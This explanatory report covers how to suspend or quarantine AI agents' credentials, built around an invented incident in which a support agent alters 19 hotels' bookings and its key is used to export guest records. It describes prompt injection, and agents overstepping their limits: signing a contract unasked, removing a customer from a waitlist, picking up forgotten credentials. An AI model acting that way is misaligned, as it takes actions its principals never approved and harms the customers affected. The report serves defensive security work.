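# Credential quarantine for AI agents: when to suspend an agent's access, and at what cost

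## Agents, credentials and owners

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, such as looking up a customer, editing a file or sending a payment, and carries them out through tools. Most of these actions require credentials. A credential is whatever another system accepts as proof of identity or permission, such as a token, a certificate or an API key (a secret string that a program sends with its requests). Credential quarantine means reversibly restricting what those credentials permit. Security teams consider it when an agent behaves abnormally, or when nobody can say who is responsible for it.

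Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), a training exercise for incident responders, describes a typical case. Ferncliff Bookings, an invented company of 35 people, sells reservation software to independent hotels. Its agent, Harbor, reads support tickets, drafts replies and makes a few routine changes itself, such as extending the hold on a room. At 08:15 one Wednesday, a hotel that has not opened a ticket in three weeks asks why six of its reservations have new check-out dates. Harbor's action log lists 214 write operations on the records of 19 customers between 02:40 and 03:55, all under one ticket from a twentieth customer, and Harbor is still running.

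There are three candidate explanations. The first is that somebody tricked the agent. The ticket contained a request for an extension "also for the other properties in my group", and the model may have taken 19 unrelated hotels for that group. Planting such text as an attack is called prompt injection. The second is that the agent is broken. The company's internal API, the interface through which software reaches the booking data, returns every customer's records if a request leaves out the customer's identifier. The model's provider had also announced a new version the evening before. The third is that somebody hijacked the agent. The API's log shows that Harbor's credential was used from an address outside Harbor's network to export the guest records of every hotel on the platform at 01:10, almost ninety minutes before the ticket existed.

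The team takes about an hour to learn all this, but it faces the decision whether to stop Harbor after only ten minutes. Stopping it would halt support work that customers expect, while leaving it on risks more altered bookings. Two of the hotels already have guests arriving that day whose reservations no longer match what the hotels told them.

A milder real incident followed a similar pattern. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, highlighted a news report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it.

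### One call, from sign-in to effect

Suppose Harbor had a sounder design and received an ordinary ticket asking to extend one hold. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe how the pieces fit together. Their text is a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind many internet standards, and one of its working groups has since adopted it under a new name. Simplified, the sequence runs like this:

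1. Harbor's program proves its identity to the identity provider, the service that keeps an organisation's accounts and vouches for them to other systems.
2. The provider checks its policy and returns an access token. Under OAuth, the widely used standard for this exchange, the token typically states which agent is calling, on whose behalf, which service should accept the token and what it permits there.
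3. The program sends the ticket and a list of available tools to the language model. The model replies with a proposed action: extend this hold.
4. The program attaches the token and sends the call to a gateway, the checkpoint that decides whether the call goes through.
5. The booking system makes the change and returns a result. The program passes the result to the model, which may propose another action, and the loop repeats until the task is done.
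6. The systems involved write log entries.

Kasselman and colleagues require that the model never have access to the token, because an attacker could use prompt injection to make the model disclose it. The surrounding program holds the credential and makes the call, so a quarantine suspends the program's access and does not change the model.

The draft requires the log to record at least the agent's identifier, the person or system it acted for, the resource, the action, the decision to allow or refuse it, the time, any risk assessment behind the decision, and any later revocation with its cause. The source of the entries also matters. Harbor's own action log covered only what Harbor's program did, and the team found the 01:10 export when it asked for the log of the API that had received the call.

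Many real deployments lack some of these parts. Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes as a consistent way for AI systems to discover and use outside tools and data. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched the internet for such tool servers and confirmed 7,973 live ones. Of these, 30.45% used OAuth, 29% accepted a fixed token or API key, and 40.55% required no credential. Suspending an agent's credential would not block its access to servers in the last group. Most of the servers that the researchers sampled from that group looked like tests or demonstrations, but one gave any caller access to more than 5,000 customer records.

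### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. Harbor passed the API's authentication checks on all 214 calls. The fault was in authorisation. The credential allowed access to any customer's records, so nothing stopped a misread ticket from affecting 19 hotels.

A narrower permission would have helped Ferncliff, but narrow permissions don't prevent every problem. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The agent is allowed to pay this vendor, and the sum is within its limit, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. Deciding when to suspend an agent is hard in large part because an agent can go wrong while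 passing every technical check.

A system may check an agent's permissions on each call, or check them once at start-up and then rely on the stored result. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, includes a scenario about a support-ticket agent whose permissions are checked only at start-up. An attacker compromises a scheduling component that the organisation had connected to the agent. Because the agent keeps using stored permissions, the attacker can invoke account-management functions that should need fresh approval each time, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Stored permissions would also weaken a quarantine, because reducing an agent's permissions has no effect until a system checks them again.

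### The kinds of credential

Agents hold several kinds of credential, and lifetime is one of the main differences between them. The issuer sets the lifetime of a token or certificate, so the figures below are only common practice.

| Credential | What it is | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Static API key | A fixed secret string; anyone with a copy can use it | Until somebody replaces or revokes it |
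| Service account | An account for software instead of a person, with its own password or key | Until somebody disables the account; its password or key may change sooner |
| Access token | A string from the identity provider, good for particular services and permissions | Minutes to hours |
| Refresh token | A string that a program trades for a new access token, without a fresh sign-in | Days to months |
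| Workload certificate | A certificate that ties a running program's identity to a cryptographic key | Minutes to hours, with automatic renewal |

Static keys are the simplest credentials to set up but the hardest to reason about later. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards institute, points out that such a key does not prove identity, because any person or program that obtains it can call the service. The key also tends to give access to the whole service, and people leave copies in configuration files and logs. Harbor's credential had much the same defects. Ferncliff's policy limited service credentials to ninety days, but nobody had put Harbor's on the list for replacement, and it was still working eight months after the agent's launch.

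Access tokens expire soon after they are issued, which limits the damage if one is stolen. Refresh tokens spare users from having to sign in again every hour or so, but they also let an agent keep working for weeks after the person who approved it last signed in.

Workload certificates come closest to proving which program is calling. SPIFFE is an open standard for issuing them, and SPIRE is its reference implementation. According to *AI Identity* (2026), before SPIRE issues a certificate, it checks the requesting process's system account, the fingerprint of its software image and the cloud machine it runs on against what the organisation registered for that identity. A rogue program on the same machine therefore cannot get another program's certificate just by requesting it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the identity documents issued under the SPIFFE model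 as valid for minutes. Kasselman and colleagues see short lifetimes as an alternative to explicit revocation, because a credential stops working if nobody renews it.

In practice, many organizations change their agents' credentials infrequently or do not know how often they change. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 20% of respondents said their agents' credentials changed continuously or with each use, and 17% said daily or weekly. Another 21% said monthly or less often, 9% said rarely or never, and 33% did not know. The survey covered 228 IT and security professionals, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, and its sponsor sells identity management for agents, so the percentages are best read as rough. A separate Cloud Security Alliance survey found a similar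 pattern, with agents most often signing in through static API keys, usernames with passwords, and shared service accounts.

### Whose identity the agent uses

An agent identity is the account or identifier under which systems authorise and log an agent's actions. Some agents have their own. In Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's service for agent identities, an agent that works alone receives tokens that name it as the subject. A template, which Microsoft calls a blueprint, holds the credentials and obtains tokens for every agent built from it, so the agent's identity holds no password or key. An administrator can disable one agent or all the agents built from the template.

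An agent with delegated access acts for a person or another agent, and a well-made token identifies both parties. In Microsoft's version, the user is listed as the subject and the agent as the actor. The person approves the access without handing over a password, and the service can use both identities to decide what to allow.

In the remaining arrangement, the agent borrows credentials, signing in with a person's own or with a key that several programs share. NIST says people commonly give agents their personal and work credentials, and considers this bad practice because it breaks the link between an action and whoever is accountable for it. In Baron's survey, 52% of organisations said their agents used an application or workload identity, 43% a shared service account, 36% a dedicated identity and 31% a human user's identity. The figures total well over 100% because many organisations use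 several arrangements at once.

The type of credential an agent uses determines what a quarantine stops. Suspending a dedicated identity stops only that agent. Withdrawing delegated access can stop the agent's work for one person while it continues for everyone else. Suspending a shared key stops every program that depends on it, and suspending a borrowed human account locks out the account's owner. Shared and borrowed credentials also make the log less accurate, because it records the shared account or the person instead of the agent.

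### Owner, operator and the person served

An agent's owner is the named person or team that is responsible for it and can say what it should be doing. The operator is whoever is running it, and the person served is the one whose request it is carrying out. At Ferncliff, the owner is a particular engineer, the operator is normally the company, and the person served is whoever opened the ticket. At 01:10, the operator may have been an outsider with a copy of the key, or someone with access to the account of a contractor who had left in the spring. Eleven days earlier, that account had been used to create a second credential under Harbor's name.

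Terminology varies between sources. Microsoft uses "owner" for the technical administrator who manages an agent's settings and credentials, and "sponsor" for the person or group accountable for its purpose. Microsoft's sponsor is closer to the owner as defined above. The sponsor can authorise a suspension and may be asked during a security incident whether the agent's behaviour is expected. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses "operator" for the organisation that configures and deploys an agent, which would leave no word for an intruder who is running it.

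### How agents differ from older automated accounts

Companies have run software under service accounts for decades, and many of the problems above are old. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, agents are worse than such software in two ways: they choose their actions while running, based on inputs their developers never saw, and they can delegate to other agents.

In OpenAI's invoice example, an employee who noticed a lapsing subscription would recognise renewal as a new commitment and ask someone. Conventional software would stop because renewal falls outside its rules. An agent may infer that renewal serves its task and attempt the payment. NIST adds that agents may try several routes to a goal and may pick up forgotten credentials to gain more access. A list of what an older program was built to do is a fair guide to what it will do, but an agent's list of permissions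 shows only the outer limit of what it might do.

Agents' speed makes this worse. Harbor averaged one write every 21 seconds for an hour and a quarter, which is slow for software, yet it finished more than four hours before the first hotel complained.

Some agents also create sub-agents to handle parts of a task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that the resulting chains of delegation are not always visible to the people running the system. A sub-agent may have its own credentials, so if a team suspends only the parent agent's credentials, the sub-agent could keep working.

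## What quarantine is and how it differs from revocation

At 08:25 Ferncliff's team has more options than leaving Harbor on or shutting it down. It could block Harbor's changes to bookings and let it go on reading tickets. It could also suspend Harbor completely for an hour and then give back the same access. Both are forms of quarantine, which has to meet three conditions:

- **It is reversible.** An administrator can restore the earlier access by lifting the restriction, without creating a new identity or working out the agent's permissions again.
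- **It is limited in scope.** It restricts what a particular credential or identity may do and leaves everyone else's access alone.
- **The identity record survives.** The account, its owner, its permissions and its history stay in place, so investigators can still connect past actions to it.

Scope here means whose access changes, so fully suspending Harbor still counts as quarantine. Taking the whole booking API offline to stop Harbor does not, even though Ferncliff could restore it a minute later, because it cuts off everyone who uses the API.

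Several other measures look similar, but each fails at least one condition.

| Measure | Can the old access come back? | Does it restrict the credential? | Does the identity record survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Revocation | Only with a new credential | Yes, permanently | Usually |
| Rotation (replacing a key) | The agent keeps its access, under a new key | Only the old key | Yes |
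| Deleting the identity | No | Yes | No, or only in part |
| Stopping the agent's process | Yes, on restart | No | Yes |
| Cutting the agent's network | Yes, on reconnection | No | Yes |

Revocation is the right response once a team knows an outsider has a copy of a key, because no later finding will make that copy harmless. If the team revokes the key before it knows this, it has to replace a key that may not have been compromised. A team can also use quarantine and revocation together. Ferncliff could quarantine Harbor's identity at once, revoke the key when it finds the 01:10 export in the API's log, and lift the quarantine after Harbor has a new key and narrower permissions.

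Rotation only addresses theft. If a misread ticket caused the 214 changes, Harbor would resume with a new key and the same power to alter other hotels' bookings. Stopping the process or cutting its network would prevent Harbor from making more changes, but whoever exported the guest records from another address could do so again.

### Certificate hold and status lists

Suspending a credential is a much older idea than AI agents. X.509 is the standard format for digital certificates, including those that websites use to prove their identity. The specification *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), also known as RFC 5280, describes how an issuer withdraws a certificate. The issuer publishes a signed list of certificates that software should no longer accept, and can give each entry a reason code. Code 1 means somebody has compromised the key. Code 6, "certificate hold", marks a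 withdrawal that the issuer may later reverse.

Software should treat a certificate on hold as revoked, but unlike a revocation, a hold can be lifted. To lift it, the issuer publishes an update to its certificate revocation list (CRL) that contains only the changes since an earlier full list, and includes the certificate there with code 8, "remove from CRL". The issuer must do this even if the hold began after that full list came out, so that software that received notice of the hold also receives notice of the release.

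This precedent failed on the public web, where the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rules agreed by certificate issuers and browser makers, forbid the hold code. When Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, was considering an early version of the ban, Wilson (2013) asked in *Update Mozilla policy regarding version 1.1.3 of the BRs?* what problem it solved. Jeremy Rowley, of the issuer DigiCert, answered that most software ignored the short updates to revocation lists and kept old copies of the lists, so some browsers would go on rejecting a certificate after its hold had ended. He added that an entry disappearing from a list was a warning sign that the issuer had been compromised, and that issuing a new certificate was easier than suspending and releasing an old one.

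The case for keeping the hold rested on a dilemma that Man Ho, of the Hong Kong issuer Certizen, described in the same discussion. If an issuer leaves a disputed certificate active, people may blame the issuer for ignoring the dispute, but if it revokes the certificate, the customer may claim for losses, especially if the certificate came on a hardware token. Ferncliff's team is in much the same position at 08:25. Wilson eventually accepted the ban, though Rowley had said there were valid reasons to suspend client certificates, which identify the party connecting to a server. An agent's certificate is normally a client certificate.

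Rowley's first objection is weaker for agents than for websites. It depends on how browsers behave, which no issuer controls, whereas a company often runs both the identity provider and the gateway that its agents use. His point about reissuing is harder to answer, because there is little reason to preserve an old certificate if a new one takes seconds to issue. But the identity behind the certificate is worth preserving, along with its permissions, owner and history. For an agent whose certificates last minutes, quarantine can mean that the issuer stops renewing them until somebody has investigated.

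Newer standards define the two measures separately. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025), a World Wide Web Consortium standard, covers digitally signed credentials such as an employee card. The issuer keeps a list in the form of a string of ones and zeros, and each credential contains its position in that string. A one at that position means the credential is revoked if the list is for revocation, or suspended if the list is for suspension. The standard defines revocation as irreversible and suspension as reversible. A credential can have a position in both lists, so the issuer can lift a suspension without changing the revocation list.

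*Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) applies a similar method to a wider range of tokens, including the access tokens that agents use. Each token has exactly one status: 0 for valid, 1 for invalid (which covers revocation) or 2 for suspended. One bit can represent only two statuses, so an issuer that wants to suspend tokens must set aside at least two bits for each. An expired token stays expired even if the list marks it as valid. Services may keep a copy of the list for a time, which is one reason a suspension can take effect late. In November 2026 the specification had passed technical review at the Internet Engineering Task Force and was waiting for final editing.

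### The states of an agent

Status lists cover individual credentials, and an agent may hold several. Surapani and colleagues propose four states for the agent's identity as a whole: registered, active, suspended and retired. Registration records, among other things, the agent's owner, the tools it may call and whether it may create sub-agents. The four states are meant to keep people from treating revocation as deletion. A retired agent can no longer act, but its record remains, so an auditor can still establish who was responsible for what it did.

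The same review lists events that should trigger revocation, including the end of a task, a leaked credential, a change of model and an abnormal pattern of calls. A finished task is reason enough to revoke access, but an abnormal pattern is only grounds for suspicion, so a team can put the agent in the suspended state while investigating. However, a single suspended state cannot describe an agent that has lost part of its access and is still working.

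A more detailed scheme comes from Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, a proposal of October 2026 that no standards body has endorsed. Agents, and the components that watch them, send short messages to a status server, which passes each change on to dashboards and other software. The protocol tracks several aspects of an agent separately, including whether it is running, whether it is healthy and what it is working on. One optional aspect, governance, has five values:

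| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Normal | No restriction |
| Sandboxed | Working with reduced permissions |
| Under review | Suspended until an operator has looked at the case |
| Quarantined | Isolated after abnormal behaviour |
| Policy violation | Attempted something that policy forbids |

The protocol's "quarantined" is narrower than quarantine as defined above, which also covers sandboxing and suspension for review.

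In a typical case the agent goes from normal to under review and then to quarantined. A guardrail, meaning a component that screens what agents do, raises the alarm. Suppose one had been watching Harbor and had noticed, about fourteen changes in, that a single ticket was affecting several customers. Its message might have looked like this:

```json
{
  "aspVersion": "0.1",
  "type": "state_change",
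  "eventId": "harbor-alert-1",
  "seq": 1,
  "ts": "2026-11-04T02:45:00Z",
  "agentId": "urn:agent:ferncliff:harbor",
  "dimension": "governance",
  "from": "normal",
  "to": "under-review",
  "source": "guardrail",
  "reason": "one-ticket-many-customers"
}
```

The server uses the event identifier to discard duplicates and the sequence number to keep each sender's messages in order. The source field identifies who is reporting. The reason is a short code that must not contain sensitive data. No message may include prompts, model outputs or customer records.

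A coordinator, either a person or software acting for the operator, then checks the alert against other alerts, the agent's health, and its current tasks. It sets the agent to quarantined or sandboxed, or back to normal if the alert was mistaken. The decision reaches other components at once, and those that assign work stop sending it to the agent. An operator can clear a state that a guardrail set, but not the reverse. The agent can clear neither, so a hijacked agent cannot change its governance state by reporting that all is well.

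A coordinator may also restrict an agent that has done nothing wrong. Gosmar and colleagues recommend treating the failure of a monitoring component as a governance event, for instance by sandboxing the agents it monitors until it works again.

The protocol reports an agent's state but does not enforce it. Version 0.1 leaves each organisation to issue, narrow and revoke credentials, and it lets an operator revoke only the credential that an agent uses to send status messages. An agent could show as quarantined on every dashboard while its key to the booking system still worked. That would not meet the definition above, because the key would still permit everything it did before.

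### Degrees of quarantine

Full suspension is the simplest form of quarantine, but it stops more legitimate work than any other form. Milder forms leave the agent able to do some things, and Harbor's case shows how much their effects differ.

| Degree | What the agent can still do | Effect on Harbor |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Everything, but more slowly | Ten changes an hour would have allowed about a dozen in place of 214 |
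| Read-only access | Look things up, but change nothing | Stops the altered bookings but not the export of guest records |
| Denial of high-risk actions | Anything outside a list of forbidden actions | Depends on whether the list includes bulk exports and changes across customers |
| Loss of one tool | Everything that does not need that tool | Without the booking tool, Harbor can still read tickets and draft replies |
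| Full suspension | Nothing until somebody restores access | Stops both the changes and the export, and all support work |

A rate limit slows an agent down, which gives people more time to respond. It suits an agent whose individual actions do little harm and are easy to undo, but it protects poorly against an agent that can do all the damage in one call. Exporting every hotel's guest records may have taken only a handful of requests, so a limit of ten an hour might not have stopped it.

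Read-only access stops an agent from changing data but not from copying it. At Ferncliff, staff could correct the altered check-out dates from the log, but nobody can take back the exported guest records. If the team had suspected theft, read-only access would still have let the agent export records, the more serious of the two harms.

The effect of removing a tool depends on where it is removed. If Ferncliff deleted the booking tool from the list that Harbor's program sends to the model, Harbor would stop proposing changes, but the key would still permit them, so an outsider with a copy of the key could still make changes. Removing the tool counts as quarantine only if the booking system, or a gateway that every call must pass through, refuses the calls.

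These degrees do not form a strict scale. Read-only access to a database barely limits an agent that only writes reports from it, but amounts to full suspension for an agent whose whole job is to issue refunds. The same restriction can also affect two identities very differently, as it does in the best-documented quarantine in commercial use.

### How AWS quarantines an exposed key

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, has been quarantining customers' credentials since at least 2020. AWS monitors public code repositories and other sources, and when it finds a customer's access key there, it attaches a ready-made quarantine policy to the key's user account. It then opens a support case and notifies the customer by email and on a dashboard. The procedure applies to any AI agent that signs in with such a key, though it is not specific to agents.

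The policy is a list of denied actions, and in AWS a denial overrides any permission the account has. In the current version, which AWS (2024) last edited in March 2026, the list has 98 entries and one conditional entry. They fall into several broad classes:

- creating users, keys and roles, or changing anyone's permissions
- starting servers and other computing services, or committing the customer to purchases
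- reading, deleting or exposing stored files
- calling AI models through Bedrock, the company's service for hosted models
- obtaining further temporary credentials
- changing who controls encryption keys, or scheduling the keys for deletion

The account can still do everything else it could do before. AWS says it wants to protect the customer without disabling the key entirely, since disabling it could disrupt the customer's production systems. The policy's description gives a narrower aim of limiting unauthorised charges from fraud without affecting existing resources.

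This arrangement meets all three conditions. Detaching the policy restores the earlier access, the restriction applies to one user account, and the account and its history remain. The policy also blocks the account from detaching policies from users, so the account cannot lift its own quarantine, just as an agent under the Agent Status Protocol cannot clear its own state. The policy applies to the account rather than the key, so it also covers the account's other keys. That would have mattered at Ferncliff, where somebody had created a second credential under Harbor's name.

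AWS treats the quarantine as a stopgap. It tells customers not to remove the policy themselves and to follow the instructions in the support case, which include replacing and deleting the exposed key.

#### A deliberate leak

Tibor Hercz, a consultant at the technology firm Xebia, tested the procedure by publishing a key on purpose. He created a test user whose only permission was to list the contents of one storage folder, and pushed its key to a public repository on GitHub, the code-sharing site. The test took place on 21 March 2023, according to the logs he reproduces in *What happens when you leak AWS credentials*.

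| Time | Event | Since publication |
|---|---|---|
| 12:33:12 | Hercz publishes the key | – |
| 12:34:19 | AWS attaches the quarantine policy | 1 min 7 s |
| 12:34:32 | First calls by an outsider using the key | 1 min 20 s |
| 12:35:08 | Email from AWS arrives | 1 min 56 s |

AWS acted thirteen seconds before the first outsider did. A person reading email could not have responded that quickly, which is a good reason to automate at least the first, reversible step.

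The test does not show that the policy blocked anything. The outsider's calls failed, but according to the log entry Hercz prints, this was because the test user had never had permission to make that call. He suggests that the calls went ahead because a new policy takes a little while to reach all of AWS. Such delays do occur, but we can't tell from his log whether one occurred here. AWS responded in about a minute, but this was a single trial with one key, so it may not always respond that quickly.

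The original policy, from AWS (2020), had 28 entries, and the version that Hercz prints has 60. In October 2024 AWS (2021) extended that second version to 89. *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy*, a post by Clark (2024) for the security company Sysdig, links the additions to attacks that researchers had recently reported. Thieves had used stolen credentials to run expensive language models at the victim's cost, mine cryptocurrency on lesser-known services, or send spam. The current third version adds protection for encryption keys, among other things.

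The additions make the quarantine more severe. In 2023 the policy did not deny listing the contents of a storage folder, so Hercz's test user could still do the one thing it had permission to do. Today's version denies that action, so the same user could do nothing useful. An AI agent that reaches its language model through Bedrock under a quarantined account would lose access to the model and could no longer choose any action. AWS intends the policy to leave existing work running, but for such an agent it now comes close to full suspension.

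A list of forbidden actions is never complete. Clark notes that AWS's policy restricts only a limited set of actions, and Hercz warns that an intruder with a powerful key could still do damage. AWS has to write one list for millions of customers whose legitimate work it can't predict, so it can deny only what is commonly abused. A company that quarantines its own agent knows what the agent is for, so it can name the few actions that remain permitted and deny the rest, which also covers abuses nobody has thought of yet.

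### Hard cases

Suppose a suspension takes effect after Harbor has changed a check-out date but before it has told the hotel. This is still quarantine, because the team can restore Harbor's access. But restoring access doesn't undo the consequences of the suspension, and it won't by itself send the missing message. In the Agent Status Protocol, a paused agent is one that an operator has suspended, and it takes on no new work. A draining agent also takes on no new work, but it finishes what it has begun. Draining is better for customers if the agent is merely unreliable. If somebody has hijacked the agent, draining would defeat the purpose of the suspension, because the work in progress may be the attack.

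Suspending a parent agent's identity meets all three conditions even if sub-agents with their own credentials continue the harmful task. In the scheme of Gosmar and colleagues, each agent has its own governance state, so marking the parent as quarantined does not mark its sub-agents. A team therefore has to decide whether to suspend one identity or everything acting on its behalf. Suspending everything requires a record of which sub-agents exist. Surapani and colleagues list revocation across several steps of delegation as an open problem in agent identity.

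The reverse case, in which a team suspends a sub-agent, is easier to overlook. The parent may keep waiting for the sub-agent's result. The protocol's check for stalled agents ignores tasks waiting on another agent because such waits are usually legitimate, so the parent would look healthy while making no progress. A maximum duration for each task would expose the problem.

Stopping an agent's process while its key still works is not quarantine. A dashboard would correctly show Harbor as offline, and a tired engineer might conclude that the danger had passed. But anyone with a copy of the key could still use it, and if another program restarted Harbor automatically, the agent would come back with its full permissions. Stopping the process is still worth doing when an agent is causing damage by the minute, provided somebody also restricts the credential. A simple test is to try the agent's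 key from another machine and see whether the receiving service refuses the call.

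## Which identity an action ran under

Before a team can suspend anything, it has to decide which credential or identity to suspend. The log is the obvious place to look, but a log entry can leave four questions open:

- Which credential did the caller use?
- Which agent used it?
- On whose behalf was the agent acting?
- Who was running the agent?

Suppose Ferncliff had saved some effort by giving one key for the booking API to three agents: Harbor, a refund agent called Ledger, and Concierge, which answers guests' questions. All three run on the same server. Four lines from the API's log might look like this:

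```
TIME      CREDENTIAL    FROM          ACTION             RECORD
09:02:11  bookings-key  10.0.4.17     read reservation   hotel 31
09:02:14  bookings-key  10.0.4.17     change check-out   hotel 31
09:02:14  bookings-key  10.0.4.17     issue refund       hotel 08
09:02:19  bookings-key  203.0.113.50  export guest list  hotel 08
```

Each line identifies the credential but doesn't answer the other three questions. The refund looks like Ledger's work, but any holder of the key can issue refunds, so Harbor could have done it after misreading a ticket. The lines don't show whose request led to the change at hotel 31, or whether anyone made one. The export came from an unfamiliar address, which could mean that a thief has the key or that Ferncliff moved Concierge to another server last week.

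The team can block the key without knowing more than this. To avoid blocking everything that uses the key, it needs to know which agent made the call. To judge whether the call was legitimate, it needs to know who asked for it. If an outsider is running the agent, asking the recorded owner to fix it won't help.

### How attribution fails

A survey cited in *AI Identity* found that 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys, while 21.9% treated agents as separate identities. A copied key is identical to the original, so no technical check can distinguish the two holders. Ferncliff could compare the API's log with the agents' action logs and investigate any call missing from the agents' logs. This works only if the agents' logs are complete, and an intruder who controls an agent's program may be able to alter its log.

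A borrowed human sign-in is worse in one respect, because the log then shows a plausible but wrong identity. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls this impersonation. Within the rights the token grants, the receiving service cannot distinguish the agent from the person. If an agent using an engineer's account alters a booking, the log attributes the change to the engineer.

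It is hard to keep agents that operate a web browser from acting under a person's identity, because they click and type on pages where the person has already signed in. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) points out that these agents also bypass the controls that services apply to their APIs. The paper, written for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online sign-in, adds that an agent in a team's chat channel may combine instructions from several people with different permissions, which no popular protocol supports. Even an accurate record might then be unable to link an action to one person.

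Attribution can also fail when every system keeps a good log. Harbor might sign in to the ticket system through OAuth, to the booking API with a key and to cloud storage with a workload certificate. One task would then leave entries under three names, with nothing to connect them. *AI Identity* describes the same problem with tools reached through MCP, where each tool keeps its own log and no shared record links a user's request to the calls it caused.

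Gateways can obscure which agent acted. South describes a gateway that accepts a detailed agent token and exchanges it for the simple API key that an older system expects. This is a practical way to connect older systems, but they then log the same gateway key whichever agent is calling, so investigators need the gateway's log to identify the agent. It helps if the gateway creates one identifier per task and every system records it, though some older systems have nowhere to put it.

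#### Chains of sub-agents

*Auditable Agents* (2026) gives an example of a broken chain. Agent A delegates a task to agent B, which picks a third-party add-on while running. The add-on calls an outside API and receives sensitive data. The audit log records B's call, but not that A started the task or that B chose the add-on at runtime.

The paper proposes a measure called attribution completeness, the fraction of actions for which investigators can recover the whole chain. If they could trace all but ten of Harbor's 214 changes back to a ticket, completeness would be 204/214, or about 95%. Even a high percentage doesn't show which changes couldn't be traced, and those ten may be the ones an intruder made.

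Surapani and colleagues consider a call with a valid credential that can't be traced to a person more dangerous than a call with no credential, because it passes every check and looks legitimate. They cite a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity company Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. The trail can be lost when an intermediate agent discards or summarises the task that the person approved, or when a system deletes its log before anyone investigates.

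Summaries make actions especially hard to attribute. *SARC* (2026), a proposed governance framework for agents, considers a workflow that condenses the output of several worker agents into a statement that "the agent" decided something. Nobody can tell afterwards whether an agent was following a person's instruction or acting on its own initiative.

#### Credentials that belong to somebody else

A stolen credential can leave a complete, well-formed trail to the wrong person. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, proposes that AI agents act through entities it calls A-corps, which sign every action with a key or token. An investigator would follow the token through the delegation chain to a master key, and then to a human principal. Courts could then assign responsibility based on who holds the keys, without deciding whether an agent remains the same agent over time.

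This may be a sensible rule for liability, since it gives people a reason to look after their keys, but it is a poor guide to what happened. If a thief uses an employee's token, the actions can be traced only to the employee. The paper notes that a company can revoke one employee's token after a laptop theft without affecting anyone else, but revocation doesn't correct the entries already logged under that employee's name. *Auditable Agents* distinguishes knowing who had permission to act from knowing who caused the outcome.

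### One identity per agent

The simplest remedy is to stop sharing the key. Ferncliff would register Harbor, Ledger and Concierge separately, issue each its own credentials, switch the three programs over, and revoke the old key. Until the old key is revoked, anyone with a copy can keep making calls that nobody can attribute, but people are tempted to skip this step in case something still depends on the key.

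A traceable identity lets other services check which agent is calling, lets investigators attribute its actions afterwards, and lets the team suspend one agent without suspending the others. Ferncliff, for example, could stop refunds by suspending Ledger while Harbor kept answering tickets.

However, a new model version or rewritten instructions may change how Harbor behaves, and the log will still record the same name, "harbor". This would have mattered at Ferncliff, where the model's provider had announced a new version the evening before the altered bookings. South recommends adding details such as the model and its version to the agent's identity.

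One agent may also run as thousands of copies at once. *AI Identity* therefore separates four kinds of identity that people often confuse.

| Kind of identity | What it identifies | What it leaves open in Harbor's case |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained model | Which of the many agents built on that model made the call |
| Agent | A model with particular instructions and tools | Which running copy of Harbor made the call |
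| Workload | One running program | What the program will do next |
| Delegated | Authority received from a person or organisation | Whether the person wanted this particular action |

A dedicated identity doesn't show on whose behalf Harbor acted. If the credential is a key that somebody could have copied, the identity also doesn't show that Harbor's program made the call.

### Naming the person and the agent

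OAuth token exchange can put both the person served and the acting agent into one token. Applied to an ordinary ticket at Ferncliff, it would work like this:

1. A hotel manager signs in to open a ticket, and the support system receives a token that identifies the manager.
2. Harbor's program sends this token to the identity provider, together with a second token that identifies Harbor.
3. The provider checks both tokens and decides whether Harbor may act for the manager. The manager's token can contain a "may_act" entry that lists Harbor as an authorised actor.
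4. The provider issues a new token for the booking API that identifies both parties.
5. The API checks the new token and logs both names.

The contents of the new token might be:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.ferncliff.example",
  "aud": "https://bookings.ferncliff.example",
  "exp": 1793783100,
  "scope": "extend_hold",
  "sub": "manager@hotel31.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "harbor"
  }
}
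```

The first three entries give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, and the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970 (here 09:05 UTC on 4 November 2026). The scope is what the token permits. The outer "sub" (subject) is the manager, and the "act" entry identifies Harbor as the actor.

Both names are useful before anything goes wrong as well as afterwards. The API can compare the token's subject with the record the agent is trying to change, and refuse a change at hotel 8 if the subject is the manager of hotel 31. That check would have stopped Harbor's changes to the 19 unrelated hotels.

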